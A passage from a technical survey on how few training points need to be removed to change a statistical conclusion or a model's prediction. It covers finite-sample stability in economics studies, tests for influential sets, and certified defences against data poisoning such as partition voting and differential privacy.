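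NetApprox tries a grid of possible values for the other coefficients. Once those values are fixed, finding the fewest removals is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that is easy to solve. NetApprox solves one for each grid point and keeps the smallest answer. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A companion method computes a lower bound on the number of removals needed. For 116 of 156 regressions on pairs of variables in the Boston data, NetApprox's answer was within a factor of two of this bound.

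Freund and Hopkins had optimization software search over the coefficients and the removals together. This method works on larger problems, and it exposed a common mistake. Two published studies had used the influence-score search of Broderick and colleagues and reported the size of the set it found as the minimum needed to change their results. For the study of incarceration in the American South, the reported minimum was 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of less than 6%. For the study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, the reported minimum was 5%, and Freund and Hopkins found a set of about 3%.

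Rubinstein and Hopkins later tightened both the upper and lower bounds on the smallest set for the study of dictatorships. A greedy search found 110 observations, out of 3,895, whose removal flips the result, and their algorithm proved that at least 29 must be removed. The smallest set could therefore be just over a quarter the size of the best known one. In one of the other regressions they checked, the greedy search found a set of five points, and their algorithm proved that no smaller set would work.

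### What carries over to neural networks

The exact formulas don't apply to neural networks, but training points still interact, and refitting still helps. Hu and colleagues compared one-pass and greedy searches on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits. For the network, they averaged over five training runs and removed up to 50 images. In all three cases, the greedy search found sets that were more influential on average, at every set size they report.

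However, refitting after every removal takes a lot of computing time. A greedy search for a support of 250 CIFAR-10 images, using the guided search's 20 networks per step, would train 5,000 networks for a single test image. The guided search trains only 160. At 17 seconds per network, the greedy search would take about a day on one chip, not counting the time to rescore the images. Hu and colleagues used approximations to avoid most of the retraining.

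Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, try to account for interactions without retraining. They add a term for every pair of removed points to the usual sum:

estimated effect of removing S = (sum of influence scores) + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

Here N is the number of training points, uᵢ/N is the estimated change in the parameters from removing point i, and H_f describes how the output of interest curves as the parameters change. The extra term is large when removing each of the points changes the parameters in a similar direction, as happens with near duplicates.

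Tests of the new estimate covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They used groups of similar training points, for which simple sums work worst. The new estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the simple sum in every case, raising the rank correlation with retraining results by up to 0.67.

This correction solves less of the problem for data support than it seems to. Heo and colleagues measured the average loss on a test set, not whether a single prediction flips. The correction also misses the amplification that occurs in linear regression. A linear regression prediction is a linear function of the parameters, so H_f is zero and the extra term disappears. The same is true of the margin in two-class logistic regression. Amplification in these models comes from errors in the estimated parameter change. An older second-order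 method corrects that estimate, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable.

Interactions between training points also make attribution methods harder to compare. Hu and colleagues suspect that methods may get a high linear datamodeling score partly because they fit the assumption that the effects of individual points add up. They call for measures that take interactions into account.

A set that passes the retraining check gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, so search failures such as masking and amplification can only make reported supports too large. The small supports reported for CIFAR-10 images, apart from the few that failed the check, therefore still show that removing a few training points is enough to flip the prediction. Large supports are much weaker evidence that many removals are needed, as are failed searches, such as those for most of the student essays.

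The bias probably also varies from one prediction to another. If one test image depends on a cluster of near duplicates and another depends on the same number of unrelated photographs, a search based on single-point scores may report a larger support for the first. This should affect datamodels less, since their weights capture some of the joint effect. With influence scores from one trained model, two test images may differ in reported support size because the search worked better on one of them.

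## Finite-sample stability: when dropping a little data changes the answer

Many of the regression searches described above began as checks on published research. A policymaker who reads that a programme raises incomes may want to know whether the finding would hold without a few of the households in the study. Finite-sample stability is how little a result changes when an analyst drops some of the data. Broderick and colleagues developed a general way to measure it and explained how a result can be highly significant yet depend on a small share of the data.

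### The largest change and the smallest fraction

Let φ be the quantity of interest, such as the estimated effect of a programme, and let N be the number of data points. Broderick and colleagues define

Ψ(α) = the largest change in φ from dropping at most a fraction α of the data

α*(Δ) = the smallest α for which Ψ(α) is greater than Δ

The size of Δ depends on which conclusion is to be overturned. Suppose an estimate is positive and significant. Making it insignificant requires a Δ smaller than the estimate itself. Reversing its sign requires a Δ larger than the estimate, and making the reversed result significant requires a still larger one.

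Data support is α* applied to a single prediction. If φ is minus the average margin on a test example, and Δ is the average margin with all the training data, then increasing φ by more than Δ makes the average margin negative. The support size is therefore N times α*(Δ).

The analogy to neural networks is looser than this suggests. Broderick and colleagues consider estimates that solve a smooth equation exactly, as a least-squares fit does. These estimates change gradually as the weight on a data point falls from 1 to 0. Under some further conditions, dropping a small fraction α of the data changes the estimate by at most a constant times √α, and the error of the linear approximation is at most a constant times α, which is much smaller when α is small. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. Averaging the margin over seeds doesn't make these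 bounds apply, so we need the retraining check to test whether the approximation is accurate.

A test margin also doesn't normally have a standard error, which the rest of the theory relies on. The closest equivalent would be how much the average margin varies between freshly collected training sets.

### Signal, noise and shape

Let dᵢ be the estimated change in φ from dropping point i, with φ chosen so that an increase of Δ reverses the conclusion. Adding up the dᵢ can badly misjudge the effect of dropping a group, as the examples of masking and amplification showed, but it leads to a simple criterion. Broderick and colleagues use three quantities:

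- The signal is Δ, the change needed to reverse the conclusion.
- The noise is σ = √(N Σᵢ dᵢ²).
- The shape, for a given α, is the sum of the αN largest dᵢ, leaving out any negative ones, divided by σ.

The largest first-order change is the noise times the shape, so dropping a fraction α can reverse the conclusion when

signal / noise ≤ shape

The sum of the squared dᵢ is a standard estimate of the squared standard error of φ, so the noise is √N times the standard error. The standard error shrinks as N grows, while the noise approaches a constant. For the slope of a simple regression, that constant is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the standard deviation of the input variable.

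The shape can never exceed √(α(1 − α)). To see why, rescale the scores to zᵢ = N dᵢ/σ. Their average is 0, because the influence scores of an exact solution add up to zero, and the average of their squares is 1. Let μ be the average among the dropped points. The kept points must then average −αμ/(1 − α) to bring the overall average to zero. The average square of a group is at least the square of its average, so

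1 ≥ αμ² + (1 − α) · (αμ/(1 − α))² = αμ²/(1 − α)

This gives μ ≤ √((1 − α)/α). The shape is αμ, so it is at most √(α(1 − α)). It equals this bound only if all the dropped points have one score and all the kept points have another.

When α is 1%, the limit is 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues found a shape of 0.0266 for scores with a normal, bell-shaped distribution and 0.0022 for scores from the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. Heavy tails reduce the shape even though a few enormous scores make a result more fragile. Those scores add fragility by raising the noise, and the shape is what remains after dividing by the noise.

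### At least t² points

Let t be the signal divided by its standard error. If the signal is the estimate itself, this is the usual t-statistic. Since the noise is √N times the standard error, the ratio of signal to noise is t/√N. Combining this with the limit on the shape gives

t/√N ≤ √(α(1 − α)), so αN ≥ t²/(1 − α) ≥ t²

To first order, reversing a conclusion requires dropping at least t² points. Dropping one point can move an estimate by at most one standard error, dropping four by at most two, and dropping a hundred by at most ten.

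The same reasoning applies to a linear datamodel, with its weights in place of the influence scores. The predicted support size is at least the squared margin divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example, the margin was 2.0 and the largest weights were 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. If all the other weights are zero, the bound is 4/1.38 = 2.9, so the predicted support size must be at least three images, and it was four.

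The bound applies to the linear approximation, so changing the answer in a real refit may take fewer removals. It is also often far below the number that searches find. The table below uses three sets of results that Broderick and colleagues re-examined: trials of small loans, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, and a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households.

| Result | Estimate (standard error) | t² | Points dropped to reverse the sign | Share of data |
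|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and business profit, Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Loans and business profit, Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 0.7 | 9 | 0.81% |
| Insurance and days of normal activity | 1.32 (0.56) | 5.5 | 73 | 0.33% |
| Insurance and health not being poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 30 | 155 | 0.66% |
| Cash transfers and spending, non-poor neighbours | 22.9 (10.0) | 5.2 | 21 | 0.55% |
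| Cash transfers and spending, poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 57 | 697 | 6.63% |

Refitting confirmed the reversal in every row. The counts of dropped points come from a search that adds up influence scores, so smaller sets may exist. The Oregon standard errors allow for similarities within households, which makes t² only approximate there.

### One household in 16,500

The loan trial in Mexico, by Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, is the only row where the number of points dropped is as low as the bound allows. It covered about 16,500 households, some of them in areas where a bank had expanded its lending. Access to loans lowered business profit by an estimated average of 4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, but the estimate was not significant (standard error 5.88).

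Broderick and colleagues computed an influence score for every household in a fraction of a second. One household had a score of 4.95, so the predicted estimate without it was +0.40. They refitted the regression without that household and got +0.40, with a standard error of 3.19.

The standard error fell so sharply because that household accounted for most of it. The squared scores sum to roughly the squared standard error, 5.88² = 34.6, and this household contributed 4.95² = 24.5, or 71%. If the scores had been bell-shaped with the same standard error, reversing the sign would have required dropping about 31 households.

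The original estimate was smaller than its standard error, so nobody should have drawn a conclusion from its sign, and the reversal alone changes little. It is more troubling that when Broderick and colleagues dropped 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, the estimate rose to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. An analyst with only the remaining households would have reported that access to loans significantly raises profits.

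Similar things happened in the other six loan trials. Dropping one household in Ethiopia changed the sign of the effect on profit. In Bosnia and India, dropping one household turned an insignificant positive effect into a significant one.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose the influence scores follow a bell curve and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02. The shape is then the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the top fraction α. That height is 0.02 at 2.45 standard deviations above the centre, and about 0.72% of the distribution lies beyond that point. Dropping the most influential 0.72% of the data is therefore enough to reverse the sign, whatever the sample size.

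| Data points | t | t² | Points dropped to reverse the sign | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 72 | 0.72% |
| 1 million | 20 | 400 | 7,200 | 0.72% |
| 100 million | 200 | 40,000 | 720,000 | 0.72% |

With a million points, the estimate is 20 standard errors from zero, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for its sign. Yet removing fewer than one point in a hundred reverses the sign. The estimate is statistically significant if signal/noise exceeds 1.96/√N, which falls towards zero as the sample grows. For the sign to withstand the removal of a fixed share of the data, signal/noise must exceed the shape, which stays roughly constant.

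A finding of no effect is easier to overturn in a larger sample, because a smaller change in the estimate is enough to make it significant. If the estimate is exactly zero and the scores are bell-shaped, dropping about 0.7% of the data can make it significant when there are 10,000 points, but only about 0.06% is needed when there are a million. Broderick and colleagues point out that in a large enough sample, dropping a fixed share of the data, however small, can make any insignificant result significant.

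Dropping a little data can change the answer even when there are no outliers and the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 points from a linear relationship with a slope of 0.5, where both the inputs and the errors followed bell curves. When the errors were large compared with the spread of the inputs, dropping less than 1% of the points could reverse the sign of the estimated slope. Those points are valid data that combine a fairly extreme input with a fairly large error, and any large sample contains some of them.

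### Random and worst-case removal

The bootstrap is a common way to measure how much an estimate depends on the particular sample. An analyst repeatedly draws N points at random from the N in the data, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate each time. Each new sample omits about 37% of the original points. With a million points and a t-statistic of 20, the bootstrap estimates would almost never change sign, even though each sample omits far more than the 7,200 points whose removal would reverse the sign. The points are omitted at random, so most of their effects cancel.

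Dropping a random fraction α of the data typically moves an estimate by about √(α(1 − α)) standard errors. Dropping the worst choice of the same number of points can move it by at most √(α(1 − α)) times the noise, which is √N times the typical movement from random removal. In the example with a million points, dropping 7,200 at random moves the estimate by about 0.08 standard errors, while dropping the most influential 7,200 moves it by 20.

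*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies worst-case removal to leaderboards based on people's votes and treats it as complementary to bootstrap intervals. Bootstrap intervals assume that the data are independent draws from the population of interest. Worst-case removal doesn't require this assumption, but it also doesn't give probabilities.

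Which measure is more useful depends on how data might go missing. Broderick and colleagues mention people surveyors cannot find, people who refuse to answer, and answers garbled in processing. These losses are rarely random. The population a policy will affect also differs from the one studied, if only because time has passed.

*The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) uses the method to study what happens when students decline to let outside researchers use their learning records. More students said they would opt out after learning that they might be identifiable from the data. In some datasets, including one from the language-learning company Duolingo, losing a small, non-random share of the records could change both the sign and the significance of certain results. According to the paper, such a change doesn't make the original finding wrong, and researchers generally can't tell from the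 shared data alone what the result would have been if nobody had opted out. Worst-case removal also overstates the likely damage, since students would have to opt out in almost exactly the pattern that changes the result most.

A count of fragile results can also be misleading when many of those results were close to a significance threshold to begin with. *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) studied which genes are more or less active in gut cells from people with ulcerative colitis. Dropping less than 1% of the cells changed the results for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell changed them for hundreds. But an analysis that tests thousands of genes will leave many so near the threshold that a very small change can push them across. The signal for such a gene is its distance from the threshold,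 which can be tiny even when the estimated effect is large.

The results for groups of genes are harder to dismiss because biologists base their broader interpretations on these groups. Dropping one cell out of more than a thousand replaced two or three of the ten top-ranked groups, and dropping 1 to 2% of the cells replaced at least half.

### What theory predicts for well-behaved data

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about least squares. They assume that the data points are independent, that extreme values are very rare, and that no input variable is nearly a combination of the others. The true relationship need not be linear. With high probability, the largest change in a given coefficient from dropping k of n points is then at most a constant times

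(k/n) · log(en/k)

where e is 2.718. If k is a vanishing share of n, this goes to zero, so no small handful of points can matter much in a large sample. Azar and colleagues also prove that when k is a fixed share of n, the largest change does not go to zero, at least when the true relationship is linear and the inputs are bell-shaped. Unlike the criterion of Broderick and colleagues, this result covers actual refits as well as a linear approximation.

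The two papers agree that, in the earlier table, the share of data that must be dropped to change the answer stays at 0.72%, so the number of points grows with the sample. They disagree about how to interpret real studies in which dropping very few points is enough. Azar and colleagues argue that these studies violate the assumptions.

Extreme values cause the fragility in the cash transfer data. Broderick and colleagues had used this study to show that trimming outliers doesn't necessarily make a result stable, because Angelucci and De Giorgi, who ran the original analysis, had already removed households that spent more than 10,000 pesos. But the non-poor households spent an average of about 220 pesos, with a standard deviation of at most 273, so the cutoff was more than 35 standard deviations above the mean and left many outliers in the data. The 21 households whose removal reverses one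 estimate spent an average of 2,670 pesos. This example is therefore weak evidence that fragility can persist without outliers, and the simulation is much better evidence.

Azar and colleagues then refitted the regressions with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, and so limits how much any one household can change the estimate. For non-poor households, a greedy search now needed 124 removals instead of 21 to reverse the sign, and 162 instead of 26 in the following period. For poor households, the numbers roughly doubled or tripled. They describe the new estimates as close to the original ones and take this as support for the original findings. However, the two effects on non-poor households shrank considerably, from 23.2 to 11.2 pesos and from 21.1 to 13.4.

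The study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth covers 184 countries over 22 years. The observations whose removal reverses its result come disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years. Observations from one country in successive years tend to move together, so dropping several of them removes less information than dropping the same number of independent observations.

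Handling extreme values better doesn't always solve the problem. Broderick and colleagues also used a Bayesian model designed for the heavy tails of business profits to analyse the seven loan trials jointly. Dropping 9 households, or 0.03% of the data, made one estimated effect insignificant, and dropping 74 reversed its sign.

### Is the influence excessive?

A most influential set is selected from a vast number of possible sets because removing it changes the result most, so its effect will look large even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) proposes a significance test for whether the effect is larger than sampling variation would produce.

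The test relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random quantities much as the bell curve describes their average. Konrad and Kuschnig show that the largest influence in a linear regression follows one of two distributions. It follows the Fréchet distribution, under which enormous values are fairly common, if the set stays the same size as the sample grows and the data have heavy tails. If the data have light tails, or if the set grows slowly with the sample, it follows the better-behaved Gumbel distribution. The test has three steps:

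1. Choose between the two distributions, based on the size of the set and an estimate of how heavy the tails are.
2. Put the suspect set aside and split the remaining data into M blocks. Find the most influential set in each block, and use these maxima to estimate the distribution's location a and scale b. For the Gumbel distribution, add b log M to the location, because a full sample offers more chances for an extreme value than a block does.
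3. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

Konrad and Kuschnig apply this to a claim that rugged terrain helps African economies although it holds back economies elsewhere. Earlier work had suggested that the result depended heavily on the Seychelles and a few other small countries. Dropping the Seychelles changes the estimate by 0.077, far more than the test allows (p < 0.001). Dropping the Seychelles and Lesotho together changes it by 0.046. With a location of 0.036 and a scale of 0.007, the Gumbel distribution gives

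p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(0.046 − 0.036)/0.007)) ≈ 0.21

so this pair is not excessively influential, even though it contains the Seychelles. Lesotho offsets part of the effect, and the test also expects more from two countries than from one. An analyst who tested only the pair would miss the problem.

Whether dropping some points reverses a conclusion is a separate question from whether their influence is excessive. In data on 20,800 law students, dropping 77 students changes one racial group's coefficient from −0.041 to a significant +0.112, but their influence is not excessive by the test. Those 77 are a fifth of the 378 students relevant to that coefficient. Dropping a different set of 17 students only halves the coefficient, but their influence is excessive (p = 0.019). In the Boston housing data, dropping 6 of the 506 observations makes the link between crime and house values no longer significant,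 and their influence is also excessive.

Konrad and Kuschnig designed the test to avoid false alarms, so it will miss some problematic sets. It also assumes that the inputs and errors are independent, and it covers only linear regression. Neural networks have no equivalent test, so there is no comparable way to judge whether a support of 40 images is unusually small for a given test image or typical of a healthy dataset.

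### What to do with a fragile result

Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails their check as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. They don't recommend discarding it, since the original analysis can still be valid as a statement about the population the researchers sampled. They also suggest reporting the check alongside standard errors. A better estimator often won't help, because the signal depends on the question and the data, and analysts usually choose methods that already keep the noise low. Getting a stable answer may require a different question or different data.

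It also helps to look at the influential points themselves. In a dataset of 1,295 sparrows, Konrad and Kuschnig found that a single bird hid the relation between head size and leg length. The estimate is a negligible 0.011 with that bird and a significant 0.219 without it. The bird's two measurements would look ordinary if they were swapped, so they may have been entered in the wrong columns. When influential points are genuine, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting the results with and without them. They advise against trimming extreme values to match the rest of the data, because this creates artificial observations and may hide a real difference between groups.

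The data from the influential households in the loan trials may be genuine too, since a few businesses earn or lose far more than the rest. Broderick and colleagues suggest that average profit may then be the wrong thing to measure. If a loan programme made one borrower rich and left everyone else destitute, average profit could still rise, but few people would call the programme a success.

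## Proving that no small removal changes a prediction

The retraining check gives an upper bound on support size. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no removal of up to k training points can change a given prediction. If the prediction is correct, the certificate means that its support size is at least k + 1.

Most certificates come from research on poisoning (deliberate tampering with training data), so many of them cover added points as well as removed ones. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes classifiers that output a certified number k with each label. This number measures only how stable the label is, not whether the label is correct. As *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out, a classifier that always outputs "negative", regardless of its training data, would have a perfect certificate for every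 input. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies up to a given k.

### From one removal to many

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define a learning algorithm as having uniform stability β if removing any one point from any training set of a given size changes the loss on any example by at most β. For two-class classifiers whose label is the sign of a numerical output, they bound the change in the output instead:

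|A_S(x) − A_{S∖i}(x)| ≤ β, for every training set S, every point i in S and every input x

Here A_S is the classifier trained on S. Its real-valued output, multiplied by the correct sign, is a margin, and β limits how far one removal can lower it. A bound on the label itself would be useless. Since a label either changes or doesn't, β could only be 0 or 1, and it would be 0 only for an algorithm that ignores its data.

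Now remove k points one after another. Each step lowers the margin by at most β, so all k lower it by at most kβ. A margin m can fall below zero only if

k > m/β

If removing one training point changes the margin by at most β = 0.01, flipping a prediction with a margin of 2 takes more than 200 removals. This limit has to hold at every dataset size reached during the removals, not just for the full training set. For example, with the four nearly identical trucks, the first three removals barely change the margin, but the fourth changes it sharply.

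In the vote among five neighbours, one removal changes the lead by at most 2, whatever the data. Reversing a lead of 3 therefore takes at least two removals, which was the support size in the original example. For the order A A A B A A A B B, the lower bound is still two removals, but the support size is 4. The bound is too low here because the worst-case β doesn't depend on the extra A's after the first five points.

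Algorithms that strongly penalise large parameters have a provably small β. One example is the support vector machine, a classifier that also penalises training points on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. For a version without a constant term, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β is at most κ²/(2λn), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, n is the number of training points and κ is the greatest length of an input vector. If κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, then β is at most 0.001. They define removing a point as deleting its loss while keeping the factor 1/n in front of the other losses, so the same limit applies to each successive removal. A prediction with a margin of 1 therefore survives the removal of any 1,000 points, or 2% of the data.

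The argument also works in reverse. Suppose removing 40 points takes a margin from 2 to below zero. If the points are removed one at a time, in any order, the margin falls by more than 2 in total, so at least one removal lowers it by more than 0.05. That removal may come late, as when the last truck is removed, so every leave-one-out effect on the full dataset could still be tiny.

A β of 0.05 is very large for the purpose Bousquet and Elisseeff had in mind, which was to bound a classifier's error rate on new data. Their bound includes the term

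(4nβ/γ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where γ is the margin below which a training example starts to count as an error, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With n = 50,000, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 27, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. One prediction as brittle as this is enough to make the guarantee empty, even for a network that is right 93% of the time. They note that an algorithm that only minimises its training error is not stable in their sense, and that a stable one has to accept a fair number of training errors. Networks that fit nearly all of their training images do the opposite.

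Uniform stability must hold for every possible training set, whereas Azar and colleagues study what holds with high probability when the data are well behaved. Besides their limit on the change in one coefficient, they show that least squares keeps the same error rate after any k removals, provided k is far below √(np)/log n, where n is the number of training points and p is the number of input variables. For 50,000 points and 100 variables, that expression is about 207. The result applies to typical datasets, but nobody can confirm from one dataset that it is typical.

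### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates for neural networks by replacing one network with many:

1. Assign each training image to one of a fixed number of groups, using a rule that depends only on the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate network on each group, with the images in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same group always produces the same network.
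3. Let every network vote on the test image, and return the label with the most votes.

Deleting an image leaves all the others in their groups, so it alters one network and at most one vote. (Dealing the images out in order, like cards, would not work, because deleting the first would shift all the rest.) In the worst case, each deletion moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up and closes the gap by 2. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives

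⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋ deletions

where t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. A vote of 150 to 60 survives at least 44 deletions, after which it is no closer than 106 to 104. The same count holds for added images. An altered image counts as two changes, because it may leave one group and join another.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs. The median certificate is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

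| Dataset | Training images | Voters | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
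| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of voters, so large certificates require many voters, each trained on less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that the combined vote of 3,000 networks trained on 20 images each is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 networks have about five images per class each, and their vote is wrong more than half the time. Even with 50 voters, accuracy is 23 points below that of the ResNet-9 trained on all the images, although the voters' older network design may explain some of that gap.

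### Voters that survive a deletion

This vote count assumes that deleting a single image from a network's group is enough to change its vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption and argue that it is often far too pessimistic. Suppose 71 of 101 networks vote for the winner in a two-class problem. Reversing the result means changing 21 votes, so the ordinary certificate is 20 deletions. If changing any one of those votes takes at least two deletions, a reversal takes at least 42, and the certificate rises to 41.

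One way to prove that a voter survives any single deletion is to train it on its whole group and then once more without each member in turn. If all these models give the same label, no single deletion can change it. This leave-one-out proof works for any deterministic model. The number of models rises steeply with the number of deletions, and covering every pair already takes on the order of the square of the group size. For the 50 groups of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, covering single deletions would take 50,050 trainings. At the 1.49 minutes that Levine and Feizi report for each network, that is about 52 days on one chip.

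Hammoudeh and Lowd ran the method on tabular data, which takes much less computation to train on. They also extended voting to numerical predictions by taking the median of the voters' predictions, which stays below a threshold as long as more than half of those predictions do. On a dataset of house prices with about 2,600 training examples, they guaranteed that half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if any 1% of the training data were deleted.

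For that result, each house helped to train 17 voters. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced this reuse of training points. Reusing points allows more voters without shrinking their training sets, but deleting one house can change up to 17 votes. Finding the fewest deletions that affect enough voters is a hard covering problem, for which Hammoudeh and Lowd used optimization software.

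### Private training

Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that its behaviour reveals very little about whether any one record was in the training data. The training is random, and adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Many versions also allow a small extra probability δ, which we take to be zero here. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding noise.

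Removing k records can change a probability by at most a factor of e^(kε), and Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this into a certificate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the trained models give to the top label and the runner-up, averaged over the randomness of training. After k removals, the top label still has at least p₁e^(−kε), and the runner-up has at most p₂e^(kε). The top label therefore stays on top if

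k < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right side is 10.99, so removing any 10 points leaves the prediction unchanged. This is conservative for two classes, where the runner-up's probability has to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5, to change the prediction. That takes at least ln(5)/ε = 16.1 changes, by a bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), so removing any 16 points also leaves the prediction unchanged.

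The same reasoning applies to data support, which depends on the average margin instead of the average probability. The average margin is M₊ − M₋, where M₊ is the contribution of the runs with a positive margin and M₋ is the size of the contribution of the runs with a negative one. It stays above zero after the removal of any k points if k is below ln(M₊/M₋)/(2ε). If nine runs in ten give a margin of +2 and one gives −1, then M₊ = 1.8 and M₋ = 0.1, and with ε = 0.1, removing any 14 points leaves the prediction unchanged.

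These certificates cover few removals because the number certified grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between p₁ and p₂. At ε = 0.1, certifying 100 removals would require the top label to be about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. Lowering ε helps only up to a point, because it adds noise that makes the model less accurate and less confident.

Xie and colleagues found the ε that gave the best compromise by experiment. They studied federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without pooling their data, and in their main experiments they protected whole users instead of single examples. With 200 users and the task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, the largest certificates came at an ε of about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate and could withstand about four corrupt users. For telling airplanes from birds, the best ε was about 0.15.

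Random choice has a similar effect in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), a theoretical study of learners that pick one rule from a finite list. The learner picks each rule with a probability proportional to a weight, e^(−tL), where L is the rule's error rate on the training data. If a share η of the data changes, L changes by at most η. The paper sets t to √(ln q/η) for a list of q rules, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^√(η ln q). With 1,000 rules and five altered points out of 50,000, each weight changes by less than 3%. A learner that always picked the rule with the fewest errors could switch to a different rule after a single change to the data.

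### Distance to instability

Privacy researchers use the term "distance to instability" for nearly the same quantity as support size. It is the smallest number of records one must add to or remove from a dataset to change the result of a given computation. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) defines it this way, while *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) uses the largest number of changes that never alters the result, which is one less. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) credits the framework to Smith and Thakurta (2013).

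If the computation trains a deterministic model and labels x with it, the distance to instability differs from the support size of a correct prediction only in that it also counts additions, so it can never be larger. For example, suppose the five nearest neighbours vote on the label, and the training labels, ordered from nearest to farthest from x, are A A A B A A A B B. Flipping the prediction takes four removals but only three added B's, so the distance is 3.

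A large distance makes it safe to publish a result unchanged. Adding or removing one record changes the distance by at most 1, so a program can add random noise on the scale of 1/ε to the distance and release the label only if the noisy value exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, that threshold is 138. The program would usually withhold a brittle prediction. As with data support, computing the distance exactly is usually impractical, but for a vote among separately trained networks, half the gap in votes immediately gives a lower bound.

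### How large a certificate can be

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to label x reliably, then adding or removing a total on the order of N/n examples in a training set of N is enough to defeat any learner. They assume the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed. The intuition is that if N/n examples are corrupt, a random sample of n contains one of them on average.

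They prove the conjecture for several simple problems. In one of them, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can predict the label of x without guessing only if x is in the training data. With 10,000 equally common inputs, it takes on the order of 10,000 examples to include x. A training set of 50,000 contains x about five times, and if those copies are removed, the learner can only guess.

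If the conjecture is true, voting over separate groups is the best possible method up to a constant factor. With n examples per voter, there are N/n voters. If the right label leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certificate is half that share times N/n. For 50,000 images, 1,000 per voter and a lead of 40%, the certificate is 10.

Larger certificates would then require voters that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training each voter on copies of its images altered in more varied ways. The CIFAR-10 voters needed about half as many images to reach the same accuracy, and their certificates roughly doubled. The traffic-sign voters needed between a quarter and a third as many, and their certificates more than tripled.

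The conjecture does not limit support size in the same way, because an attacker who can only remove points is weaker. If any ten examples of each class are enough to learn an easy task, removing points does not change a prediction as long as ten of each remain, however large N is.

### Following an ordinary training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) keeps training closer to normal. For each parameter, it computes an interval containing every value that training could reach under any permitted change to the data. If every combination of values in these intervals gives the same label, the prediction is certified. For example, if a model's only parameter lies between 0.4 and 0.9, an input of 2 gives an output between 0.8 and 1.8, which is always positive. With many parameters, the certificates can be very conservative, because the intervals allow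 all the parameters to take their worst values at once.

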